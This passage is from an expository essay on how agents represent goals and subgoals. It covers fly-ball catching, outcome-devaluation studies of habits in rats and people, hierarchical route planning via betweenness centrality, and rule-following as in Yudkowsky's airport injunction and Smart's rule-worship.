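Getting to where the ball comes down is a subgoal in the normative sense, because a fielder would be right to stop running if the umpire halted play. On the optical account, however, the fielder doesn't represent that place. The fielder controls how a visual angle changes, and this leads to the ball because of the geometry of its flight, much as a list of left and right turns leads to Cummins's house because of the layout of the streets. Keeping tan α steady is also a subgoal in the normative sense, because it is only a means to the catch.

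The fielder may not represent tan α either. McLeod and Dienes acknowledged that the visual system is not particularly sensitive to acceleration and that their data did not show how the brain keeps the acceleration of tan α at zero. Fielders could get the same result by letting α rise more slowly as it gets larger, without computing a tangent.

Players' own accounts give little evidence of whether they predict where the ball will land. Discover's *Catcher of the Fly* quotes one professional as saying, "You just get a sense of where it's going to fall", and another as saying, "Beats me." The first answer could describe a prediction, but a fielder who follows the optical rule also repeatedly ends up at the landing point and might say the same thing.

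A more direct test would make the ball disappear early in its flight, while the fielder still has to change speed or direction to reach it. The fielder can't follow the optical rule once the ball is out of sight, so one who still made the right changes would have to use some stored estimate of where or how the ball was travelling.

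## Rats and people whose reward has lost its value

To find out whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of food, psychologists can change how much the food is worth to the rat. A rat that no longer wants the food has no reason to keep pressing, just as a driver has no reason to take the car keys once there is no chocolate to buy. Whether the rat stops is evidence of whether it represents food as the goal of pressing.

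### The devaluation test

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson introduced the test in 1981. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill or, as Adams and Dickinson did, by making it ill after it eats them. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

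Withholding the food prevents new learning during the test. If pellets still arrived, a rat might press, get one, dislike it and press less the next time, without knowing beforehand what the lever did. A rat that presses less from the start has apparently combined two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

These correspond to Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) restate in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. The agent must know that the action leads to the outcome, and it must be able to decide whether to act by judging the outcome against its current needs.

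Rats meet both criteria after moderate training, when they press a lever less for spoiled food than for food they still like. After extensive training they keep pressing for the spoiled food, as Adams reported in 1982 and Dickinson and others later confirmed. Psychologists call this pressing habitual. On the usual account, seeing the lever triggers the press through a learned link between stimulus and response that contains nothing about food.

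*Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats kept pressing levers that had earned them a food they now disliked. The rats first learned which of two levers to press at each signal to get a sucrose pellet. After eating pellets, some rats then received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, while others received a harmless salt solution. The poisoned rats soon ate far fewer pellets. But when the levers delivered nothing, they pressed as much as the other rats and still chose the right lever for each signal. They pressed less than the others only when the levers delivered pellets again, so their dislike affected their pressing only after they had new experience of what pressing produced.

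Long training does not always have this effect. It depends partly on whether food becomes available after a period of time or after a number of presses. Rats form habits faster when it depends on time. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training when food depended on the number of presses. De Wit and colleagues also cite evidence that rats stay goal-directed if they can choose between two responses while they learn.

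### Stored values and computed values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) offered a computational explanation, which *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* summarizes as two controllers competing to direct behaviour. The first predicts the rewards an action will bring, and the second looks up a stored value for the action. Computer scientists call these methods model-based and model-free, because only the first needs a model of what leads to what.

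Suppose that every press has produced one pellet, and that a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. The controller with the model computes

value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × current value of a pellet = 1 × 10 = 10

If illness then reduces a pellet's value to 0, the result is 1 × 0 = 0 before the rat touches the lever again.

The other controller has only the number 10, which it adjusts after each press by the rule

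V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the stored value, r is the reward from the latest press, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far V moves towards r. Illness away from the lever doesn't change V, because V changes only when the rat presses the lever. During the test r is 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each press reduces V by a tenth. V goes from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90, 5.31 and then 4.78, so it takes seven unrewarded presses to fall below half its starting value.

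The stored value would fall just as fast if the rat still liked pellets, because the drop comes from the missing food. Experimenters therefore compare pressing for spoiled food with pressing for food that is still good, and they keep the test short. If the lever delivered the spoiled pellets, and each was now worth −5, the stored value would fall below half its starting level after four presses. This is roughly what happened to the poisoned rats when the pellets came back.

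An animal can use a stored value without working anything out, but the value takes many presses to become reliable. In Daw's theory, control goes to whichever controller is less uncertain. This is generally the one with the model early in training and the one with the stored value later, so the theory predicts that pressing becomes habitual with practice. The habit is also reasonable under this theory. Food seldom becomes worthless overnight, so relying on a stored value has nonlocal support, even though it leads to a few wasted presses when food does lose its value.

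The stored value represents how good pressing has been, but not what made it good. It is more than a bare link between stimulus and response, which includes no value. The devaluation test cannot distinguish between the two, because an animal with either would keep pressing.

The theory has had mixed success with people. Researchers estimate how much a person relies on each method using tasks made up of several successive choices. According to Kool (2018), these tasks make it possible to follow both influences through a session. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that compared such estimates with performance on a devaluation test. People who relied more on a model adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, as the theory predicts, but reliance on stored values was unrelated to how well they adjusted. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* even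 reports, from an exploratory analysis, that learning by stored values was associated with goal-directed behaviour. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note that researchers often use "model-based" and "goal-directed" interchangeably. These results partly support that practice, but they don't support treating model-free learning and habit as the same thing.

### One day of training or three

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for people in a brain scanner. Hungry volunteers pressed one button for M&Ms when they saw one abstract picture, and another for corn chips when they saw a different picture. Each second, there was a one-in-ten chance that a reward would become available for the next press. Sixteen people trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and another sixteen for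 twelve sessions over three days. Each person then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the buttons for three minutes, during which no food came.

The people with one day of training pressed less for the food they had just eaten. Those with three days kept pressing for it about as much as for the other food. The difference between the groups was statistically significant with or without the one outlier the researchers excluded.

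De Wit and colleagues then tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits in people by training them for longer. The last two attempts copied Tricomi's procedure outside the scanner.

| Attempt | People | What they worked for | Shorter and longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
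| 2 | 43 | Pictures of coins that counted towards a prize | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average |

None of the experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to the loss of value. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. The amount of training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the people with the most training were no worse at adjusting than those with the least.

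Small samples do not easily explain the failures. Testing 16 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as Tricomi's, and de Wit and colleagues had at least 24 in every group they compared. A detail of the instructions may matter more. Tricomi's participants were told only on their first day that they needn't keep pressing if they wanted no more food. Those who trained for one day had just heard this when the test began, while the others had heard it two days before. De Wit's participants heard it every day. De Wit and colleagues thought this detail was probably minor, but it could make the groups behave differently even if no habit had formed.

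Four laboratories then repeated the experiment on 306 people, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. In all five samples, people on average pressed less for the food they were full of, and the length of training made no significant difference.

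However, the averages hid a split. Pool and colleagues grouped the 306 people by how much they had adjusted, and 212 were in a group that had changed their pressing little or not at all. The proportion was about the same after one day of training (101 of 149) as after three (111 of 157). They suggested that most people form a habit on this task within a single day, so further training adds nothing.

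In an exploratory analysis of only 199 people, they also found an effect of training among those who reported little anxiety and worry, but none among those who reported a lot, who seemed habitual from the start. Anxious people may avoid volunteering for brain scans, which could explain why only Tricomi had found the effect. But Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment inside a scanner and still found no effect of training, which counts against this explanation.

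### Did they still want the food?

Participants in these experiments did not have to eat their winnings during the test, so someone who had just eaten a large bowl of M&Ms may still have wanted to earn more for the evening. Others may have kept pressing because they were bored or thought the aim was a high score. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that people had reasons like these for many of their supposed habits.

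They replaced the food with money. Their 107 participants, all students, pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to their pay. After training, they read that one of the two would now reduce their pay. As in the earlier replications, longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change. But this time 71 of the 107 adjusted strongly, and most of the remaining 36 adjusted to some extent. Weak adjustment was also more common after one day of training (24 of 55 people) than after three (12 of 52). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day is enough to create a strong habit, because further practice should not weaken it.

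Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data of Pool and colleagues and found that people whose liking for the food had fallen less also changed their pressing less. The correlation was only 0.20, but ratings of how pleasant a snack is may be too rough to show a closer connection. Sorting people by the change in their pressing also caused errors. In Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' own data, some people who never pressed for the spoiled outcome during the test still counted as insensitive, because they had pressed so little during training that their pressing could hardly fall.

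The argument is a persuasive criticism of the method but a weaker account of what everybody in the food experiments was doing, because Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not run a comparison group with food. Telling people outright that gold now costs them money may also encourage them to think before they press.

### Habits under time pressure

People may have habits that they can suppress when they have time. In a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people learned four responses to four stimuli over one session or four days, and the experimenters then switched two of the responses. Those with more practice made the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. In a self-paced button task, people have all the time they need and only have to refrain from pressing, whereas Hardwick's participants had to make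 a different movement.

In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) discuss a theory in which a habit supplies a default response and an outcome-sensitive controller intervenes when that response is no longer appropriate. On this view, someone who passes the devaluation test may have a habit as well as a goal.

Recent attempts to reveal habits in people have had mixed results. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version of the task and about 30 per cent in another. Longer training on the phone game in *A novel free-operant framework*, which people played in their daily lives rather than in a laboratory, made them less sensitive to the reward's loss of value. The most engaged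 players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they practised more and earned more rewards. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) tested another classic method, in which the action no longer makes the reward more likely, and found it no better at detecting habits after three days of training.

Extensive training can make rats insensitive to the value of an outcome under some conditions, but nobody has shown that training on the standard button task reliably does the same to people. People may still have habits. De Wit and colleagues mention a study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room.

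### Choosing a goal by habit

The devaluation test classifies an action as either goal-directed or habitual. Cushman and Morris (2015) argued in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* that a single action can be both, because people may choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Planning is more flexible than habit but takes more computation. Someone who works late might head for the same café every evening without considering anywhere else, yet easily find another way there when a road is closed. They choose the café by habit, but they represent it as the place to get to and use that representation to choose their route.

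A lucky accident can distinguish this arrangement from both a plain habit and full planning. Suppose that buttons A and B usually open a blue box, and buttons C and D a red one, but that any button occasionally opens a green box instead. Someone presses A to get the blue box, but the green box opens and contains a prize. A full planner learns nothing about which button to press, since all four are equally likely to open the green box. The prize would strengthen a habit of pressing A but have no effect on B. If the person now becomes more likely to press B as well, the prize must have strengthened their tendency to aim for the blue box.

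The café is a goal by any ordinary standard, but its regular customer could fail a devaluation test. If the food there became bad, they might still set out for it the next evening and even work out a detour on the way. This behaviour would be partly habitual, because they kept going despite the bad food, and partly goal-directed, because they worked out a detour. In this case the choice of destination is partly habitual, but how people choose intermediate places on a route is a separate question.

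Habit and planning can also combine the other way round. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks to the usual door of his office building, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and then turns towards one that is open. Familiar surroundings trigger his usual walk, and the closed door makes him think about where he is going. He had a reason to be in his office all along, but habit had determined his route. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, likewise propose that habits and goal-directed actions can work together in a hierarchy as well as compete.

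Planning and habit may even combine within one calculation. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* that people plan to a limited depth and rely on habit beyond it. Deep Blue similarly used its piece count to help evaluate positions where its search stopped. An agent that plans this way could respond at once when a reward one step away loses its value, but not when a more distant one does. Whether it passed the test would therefore depend on where in the sequence the experimenter changed the value.

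### What failing the test cannot show

An agent that keeps working for a reward that has lost its value may not represent the reward. But it may also still want the reward, or be working for something else, such as the experimenter's approval. It may have learned what the action leads to but not have had time to use that knowledge. Or it may represent a goal that it selected by habit, like the café's customer. The professor at the closed door shows that even someone who knows better and has a clear goal can briefly act as if he lacked both the knowledge and the goal.

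The test also cannot separate a strong habit from weak control over habits, because either can lead to continued pressing. This matters in psychiatry, where researchers have used devaluation tests to argue that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder form habits too readily. De Wit and colleagues point to a study in which such patients' failures were related to their knowledge of which response produced which outcome, but not to their knowledge of which response went with which stimulus. That suggests weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, tried to measure the two separately by giving 60 people a task in which a practised sequence sometimes matched the action they needed and sometimes conflicted with it.

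Brain activity may provide separate evidence. Tricomi and colleagues found that the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain, responded more strongly to the pictures as training went on. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) report that the pattern of activity there distinguishes the two kinds of control (*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*). With trained neural networks, researchers can also change the internal activity and see how this affects behaviour.

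Passing the test is better evidence of a represented goal, but it is not conclusive either. Vázquez-Millán's participants came to dislike both the spoiled reward and the picture that had signalled it. Someone might therefore press less because the picture had become unpleasant, without thinking about what the press would produce. Experimenters can check this by using two actions with different rewards in the presence of the same signals, then spoiling one of the rewards. Dislike of the signals would reduce both actions equally, so an agent that gave up only the action leading to the spoiled reward would have to know which action led to which reward.

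## People dividing a route into stages

People often plan a route to an unfamiliar place in stages, for example by first working out how to get to the station and then how to get from there to a museum. The station is a subgoal in the normative sense, and usually a represented one too, since people can name it and choose their steps to reach it. It is less clear why they pick the station rather than another place on the way, and whether they know the reason.

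### What a stage saves

Suppose a traveller has three choices at each step and the destination is eight steps away. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 paths of that length. If the traveller knows a place halfway along the best route, two four-step searches are enough, and together they cover only 2 × 3⁴ = 162 paths. Knowing the halfway place therefore reduces the time or computation needed to find a route by a factor of about 40.

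Simon's burglar could hear when each dial was right, but a traveller gets no such signal at a good halfway place. A traveller who tried one candidate after another, with two four-step searches for each, would by the forty-first have done as much searching as if the route had not been divided. Stages therefore help only someone who can choose them with little effort.

A badly chosen stage can also make the journey longer. If the traveller picks a café four steps from the start but six from the destination, the two searches cover 81 + 729 = 810 paths, and the walk takes ten steps instead of eight. The reduction in searching may still be worth the two extra steps. But if the café is eight steps from the destination, the searches cover 6,642 paths, more than with no stage at all, and the walk takes twelve steps. Solway, Diuk and colleagues demonstrated this in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014)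 with simulated agents that learned their way around a set of connected rooms. An agent with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned the shortest route much faster than one without routines. An agent with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either.

Some detours are worth making deliberately. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", a technique mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker looking for a bridge in fog heads for a point on the river well to the left of the bridge. On reaching the water, the walker knows to turn right, whereas someone who had aimed straight for the bridge and missed would not know which way to turn.

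Planning in stages can determine whether someone finds a route at all. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulated planners that tend to lose their place in a long sequence of imagined actions. Planners that could skip from one subgoal to the next, without imagining every step between them, still reached the goal when their memory was severely limited.

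### A model that includes planning cost

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues modeled which subgoals are worth having. In their example, someone has to get from work to the post office, a journey they rarely make. They may find it easier to plan a route to a café they know and another from there, even if this is not the quickest way.

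The model has three nested levels. The lowest level is a search program that finds a sequence of steps from one place to another. The middle level is a planner that chooses which subgoals to visit on a particular journey, and in what order. The top level selects the subgoals that the planner can choose from on every journey in the environment.

The value of planning a stage from place *s* to place *z* is

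R(*s*, *z*) = Σ P(*π*, *t* | *s*, *z*) × (−|*π*| − *t*)

Here *π* is a route, |*π*| is its length, *t* is the time the search takes, and P is the probability that the search produces that route in that time. Probabilities are needed because the programs make some choices at random. The planner adds up these values over the stages of a journey and picks the sequence with the highest total. It may also head straight for the destination, so it never has to use a subgoal. The best set of subgoals has the highest value averaged over all the journeys the agent might have to make.

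If every path examined takes one unit of time, the eight-step journey is worth −8 − 6,561 = −6,569 without a stage and −8 − 162 = −170 with the halfway place as a stage. Using the café six steps from the destination gives −10 − 810 = −820, so the planner would prefer it to no stage. The model gives a unit of thinking the same weight as a step of walking. This assumption is convenient, but real travellers may think for quite a while to avoid a long walk.

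The best subgoals depend on how the agent searches. Breadth-first search examines all places one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on, and must store every place it has examined. Iterative deepening follows one path at a time up to a fixed depth and starts again with a greater depth if it doesn't find the destination. It needs little memory but examines the same places repeatedly. On a small grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the computation both methods needed. It increased the computation for a random walk, which will probably reach the destination without passing through the midpoint.

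This dependence complicates a theory of human subgoals, because nobody knows which method people use. Correa and colleagues acknowledged that their participants' moves provided little evidence about this. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people plan further ahead on some problems than on others, but it did not establish which method they use either.

The model also has a difficulty as an account of what people do, because finding the best set of subgoals by checking every possibility takes more computation than finding the route. An agent that did this would save no computation by using subgoals. Correa and colleagues therefore asked whether a rule that requires less computation picks out nearly the same places.

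### Places on many shortest routes

One such rule uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. For example, two neighbourhoods of four places each might be joined only by a bridge, which touches one place on each side. Within a neighbourhood, every place is next to every other. Of the 28 pairs that the eight places form, 16 have one place on each side, and any route between those two places crosses the bridge. The bridge therefore has high betweenness, although it has only two neighbours. A place that doesn't touch the bridge has three neighbours but lies on no shortest route between two others.

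Correa and colleagues compared the rules and theories on all 11,117 connected maps that can be drawn with eight places and two-way links. The places that saved the most effort under iterative deepening tended to have high betweenness, while those that saved the most under a random walk tended to have many neighbours. Correa and colleagues found the agreement between betweenness and iterative deepening empirically and knew of no proof connecting the two.

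They then tested people on 30 of these maps. Each participant learned one map, whose places appeared as icons arranged at random in a ring, so people could not use distance on the screen to find a route. While moving, they saw only the links from their current place, but every four trips they could look at all the links. They made 30 trips of two or more steps, alternating with 30 one-step trips that kept them from visiting the central places far more than the rest. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included in the analysis.

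Afterwards, with the links hidden, participants answered two questions about each of ten journeys. They chose a place they would visit along the way, and later a place they would set as a subgoal, clicking on the destination if they would set none. At the end, they chose once which place they would want for instant teleportation if they did the task again. When added up for each place, answers to the first two questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). The teleportation answers correlated less strongly with them (0.58).

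The experiment compared the model with two other theories of how people should divide up a task. Solway and colleagues proposed that the best division gives the shortest description of all the optimal routes, because the same segments can be reused in many routes. They proved that this division also minimizes the typical number of trial-and-error attempts needed to find a route. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* proposes instead that people infer clusters of places, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. The table shows how much better each theory or rule predicted the answers than random choice did. Higher numbers mean a better fit.

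| What makes a place a good subgoal | Place to visit | Place to set as a subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High betweenness | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Low planning cost with iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Low planning cost with breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Short description of the optimal routes | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Position between clusters | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
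| Many visits during training | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Many neighbours | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |
| Low planning cost with a random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

Betweenness fitted best on all three questions, and planning cost with iterative deepening came second. The comparison was not entirely even, however, because the two rival theories divide a map into regions. A route from one region to the next crosses a boundary with a place on either side, so Correa and colleagues had to decide how to turn these boundaries into single subgoals. That decision may partly explain the rivals' poorer fit.

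### A rule without its reason

The result suggests that people choose subgoals by a rule that is well justified by how much computation planning takes, without working out that amount themselves. If so, the traveller represents the station as a place to get to but may not represent why stations and other central places make good stages, although the two usually go together. The expert repairer's rule about plugs is similar, except that it produces an action rather than a subgoal.

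The rule also has nonlocal support, because the model scores a set of subgoals by its average value over many journeys. A central place, such as the station, can therefore be worth keeping in mind even if it doesn't help on a particular journey. A planner that weighs the alternatives each time will leave it out of that journey, but a traveller who follows the rule unthinkingly may go through the station even when there is a shortcut.

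But Correa and colleagues asked people which places they would choose, not why, so the evidence does not establish that people are ignorant of the reason. If asked, someone might well have said that it is easy to get anywhere from the place they chose, which is close to the model's justification. People may also prefer central places for some other reason, such as remembering them better, in which case the agreement with planning cost would be incidental.

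It is also unclear how people would find the central places, because calculating betweenness exactly requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places. People could more easily notice which places come up most often on their trips, which gives an estimate of betweenness if the trips are a fair sample of shortest routes. The experiment included one-step trips to test this idea, and the number of visits predicted people's answers less well than betweenness did. Correa and colleagues left open what other shortcut people might use.

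Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, offered a possible answer. They trained neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many internal connections, to produce shortest routes on Correa's 30 maps and on 50 larger ones. When a journey had several equally short routes, the training examples included each equally often. The networks still came to favour routes through places with high betweenness, even on journeys that were not in the training examples, although they were never instructed to calculate betweenness. The effect was small but consistent, and it remained when short trips like Correa's were added. Networks trained on random walks did not develop the preference, so learning the map alone was not enough to produce it.

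The networks' preference for central subgoals rose steeply early in training, then declined as the networks learned the exceptions. At its height, it also led the networks to put central places into routes where those places did not belong. Li and McClelland predicted that people's preference would likewise weaken as they got to know a map thoroughly.

Their networks also show that a preference for routes through central places doesn't require subgoals. One version, which could fill in the places on a route in any order, tended to start with less central places, and its first choices did not match the subgoals that people name. If it had planned as people seem to, it might have filled in the central place first and then worked out the stretches on either side. An observer who sees someone often travel through the station therefore can't conclude that the person is aiming for it.

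### Whether people plan with the places they name

People may name a sensible subgoal when asked for one, yet plan their routes in some other way. Correa and colleagues checked this using journeys that people had made and later answered questions about, limited to those where the person had taken one of several equally short routes. The route passed through the place that the person later called a subgoal in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The difference is statistically clear but small. People answered the questions minutes after making the trips, which may have weakened the connection between their answers and their routes.

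People who set subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but they were no faster overall. Good navigators might be better at both setting subgoals and finding short routes. On optimal routes, people paused longer at the places they later named as subgoals, possibly to plan the next stage. The instructions had suggested setting subgoals, so the experiment can't show how often people would do it unprompted.

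Solway and colleagues had found less direct but more informative evidence. Ten people learned a map with a single bottleneck and then marked all the places on a shortest route, in any order. They tended to mark the bottleneck first. In another experiment, 21 people judged whether a given place lay on the shortest route between two others, and they gave correct answers faster when that place was the bottleneck. A planner working step by step from the start would have no reason to consider the bottleneck first.

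The same group also used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Its positions fall into three regions, one for each peg the largest disk can occupy. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one that moves the largest disk once and another that moves it twice. Of 35 people, 17 chose the first solution more often and seven chose the second more often, as one would expect if they planned the moves between regions first.

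Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) studied planning in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* without asking participants about subgoals or telling them how to plan. According to *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (2015), a commentary on the experiment, participants planned three to five moves between locations. Most moves brought small gains or losses, but three lost 70 points and one earned 140. Participants' choices fitted a model in which they broke long sequences into shorter ones and reused solutions they had found before. They also tended to stop considering any path that began with a large loss, even though a loss of 70 is worth accepting if it leads to a gain of 140.

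Huys and colleagues also found this reflex within the subtasks, where it did harm. People developed their own favourite sequences of moves for reaching particular subgoals, so habit can supply the steps between subgoals even when the subgoals come from planning. The subgoals are inferred by fitting a model to people's choices, not from what people say about themselves. The evidence therefore relies on the model being right, much as Dennett's ascriptions rely on the assumption that a chess program is rational.

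Eye movements may give a closer view of planning as it happens. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026), 34 people in virtual-reality headsets had 15 seconds to study a map from above, then 30 seconds to steer a boat to two goals, which could be in any of three or six marked places. While studying the map, people first moved their gaze widely over it and later settled near the path they would take.

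The best predictor of where people looked was how much the distances to the goals would change if a given square were blocked or opened, which is large at narrow passages and possible shortcuts. The goal locations alone predicted this much less well. A measure that favoured squares on shortest routes with a view of several goals did nearly as well as the best predictor, so people may also have been looking for good viewpoints. They may also look at a narrow passage just to check that the boat can get through, without making it a subgoal.

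People may also plan simple movements in stages. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* compared people's reaching movements with two models that differed only in whether they planned the sequence hierarchically. Many of the movements did not fit the non-hierarchical model.

These studies make it likely that people plan with subgoals, but few test whether people choose subgoals because of the planning effort involved. *Structurally Guided Task Decomposition in Spatial Navigation Tasks* (He, Correa and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this by varying planning effort. It used mazes with two equally long routes to the goal, one of which had more branches and was therefore harder to plan. In one maze, both routes took 26 steps, but the model's measure of planning effort was 53 for one and 63 for the other. Forty people solved 12 mazes each. On the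 first maze, 17 of them took the route that was easier to plan, and on the last, 27 did. The trend was statistically significant, but the sample was small, and people may simply have learned to avoid the side with more junctions. That would be another simple rule that saves planning effort and that people can follow without thinking about that effort.

An experimenter could try to test whether people set subgoals to save planning or merely follow a rule of heading for central places. The experiment would remove the need to plan, much as the devaluation test removes a reward's value. Participants who had learned a map would see the shortest route drawn on it and then say which place, if any, they would set as a subgoal. Those who set subgoals to save planning should click on the destination, while those who merely follow the rule should still name the station.

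## Leaving early for the airport as a fixed rule

Someone who always travels by way of the station may not know what the habit saves. Other people know what their rule is for and still refuse to reconsider it each time they apply it. Many travellers, for example, leave for the airport half an hour earlier than seems necessary and usually spend the extra time at the gate.

Suppose that a traveller counts half an hour of waiting as a loss of 30 units and a missed flight as a loss of 600. She misses one flight in ten if she leaves when it seems necessary, and one in a hundred if she leaves half an hour earlier. Leaving earlier therefore reduces her average loss from missed flights by (0.10 − 0.01) × 600 = 54 units per flight, while the extra waiting adds a loss of 30.

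But when the time comes to leave, she is answering her email. The roads look clear, and she estimates that leaving now would reduce the risk by only three percentage points. That is worth 0.03 × 600 = 18 units, so she stays. The margin is worthwhile whenever it cuts the risk by more than 30/600, or five points, and she has wrongly estimated that it would cut less. If she makes this mistake before every trip, she will do better by following a rule than by using her own judgment.

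### Nonlocal support

The rule wastes her time on some days. Suppose the roads are quiet for a quarter of her trips, when her risk is 1 per cent whether she leaves early or not, and busy for the rest, when the margin cuts it from 13 per cent to 1 per cent. The averages are still 10 and 1 per cent. Over 100 flights, her choices cost the following:

| | Cost of waiting | Flights missed | Total cost |
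|---|---|---|---|
| Decide each time, underestimating the risk | 0 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Always leave early | 3,000 | 1 | 3,600 |
| Leave early only when the roads are busy | 2,250 | 1 | 2,850 |

The half-hour achieves nothing on the 25 quiet days. The rule has nonlocal support because its justification covers the hundred trips together but not each of those 25. Leaving early only on busy days would be better still, but she would have to tell the days apart. Leaving early gains her 72 − 30 = 42 units on a busy day and loses her 30 on a quiet one. If she judges each day correctly with probability *q*, her average gain per flight is

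0.75 × *q* × 42 − 0.25 × (1 − *q*) × 30 = 39*q* − 7.5

The rule gains her 24, so her judgment would have to be right about 81 per cent of the time to do as well.

Yudkowsky used the airport example in 2001 and called such a rule an injunction. An injunction is a planning heuristic that is justified at least partly by its effects beyond the case at hand, or that applies regardless of most details of the situation. People consider once what adopting the rule would do, then follow it even when the case at hand seems to favor an exception. This saves thinking, and Yudkowsky thought it also protects people from their own emotions, because desires grow stronger as their objects come closer. For example, a traveller who decides a week ahead how early to leave is not yet absorbed in her email.

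Someone on a diet may refuse a cookie for the same reason. A hundred cookies have 5,000 calories and one has only 50, but a hundred also give a hundred times the pleasure, so the decision about one should be the same as the decision about a hundred. Yudkowsky suggested several reasons why it often isn't, including that people may think about single and recurring choices differently.

He then objected that this account is anthropomorphic. Arriving five minutes late for a flight is far worse than arriving five minutes early, and unforeseen things can delay a traveller. Anyone who considers both facts will leave a margin on each trip for the sake of that trip. An artificial reasoner that thinks fast enough could recheck the reasons every time and adjust the margin to the traffic. It would still need injunctions where the consequences were too entangled to compute or the justification took too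 long to recheck. But an unconditional rule would not strengthen its resolve, because it would feel no temptation to break the rule.

The objection is correct about the airport. If the traveller can't tell what kind of day it is, the comparison of 54 with 30 favours leaving early even for a single flight. The rule needs nonlocal support only because some days are quiet and she misjudges the risk at the last moment. Whether a rule has nonlocal support therefore depends partly on who follows it.

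### The charge of rule worship

Smart (1956) argued in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* that people sometimes should not obey a rule when obeying it does no good. Utilitarians hold that consequences determine whether an action is right. What Smart called extreme utilitarians judge each action by its own consequences and treat rules as rules of thumb. Restricted utilitarians generally judge an action by whether it follows a rule, and judge the rule by the consequences of adopting it.

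Smart imagined a rule that gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases. He called it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey the rule when you have worked out that breaking it would be better this time and know that your calculation is correct and impartial. He compared the rule to a navigator's almanac whose tables are right 99 per cent of the time, when a long calculation from astronomical data would always be right. A navigator who is short of time should use the tables, but one who has done the calculation and is sure of it would be foolish to follow the tables when the two disagree.

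Smart made exceptions for haste and bias. A man who sees somebody drowning should dive in without calculating, even though the person might turn out to be Hitler. Someone considering divorce will probably exaggerate their own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to their children, so they may do better to trust common-sense morality. A navigator who often makes mistakes may also be right to stick with the tables.

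Suppose the navigator's tables are wrong 1 per cent of the time and his calculation is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently. In 10,000 readings, the tables alone would be wrong 95 times and the calculation alone 495 times. When the two disagree, the tables are therefore about five times as likely to be right as the calculation. The traveller is in a similar position, because she knows that her estimates are unreliable when she is busy.

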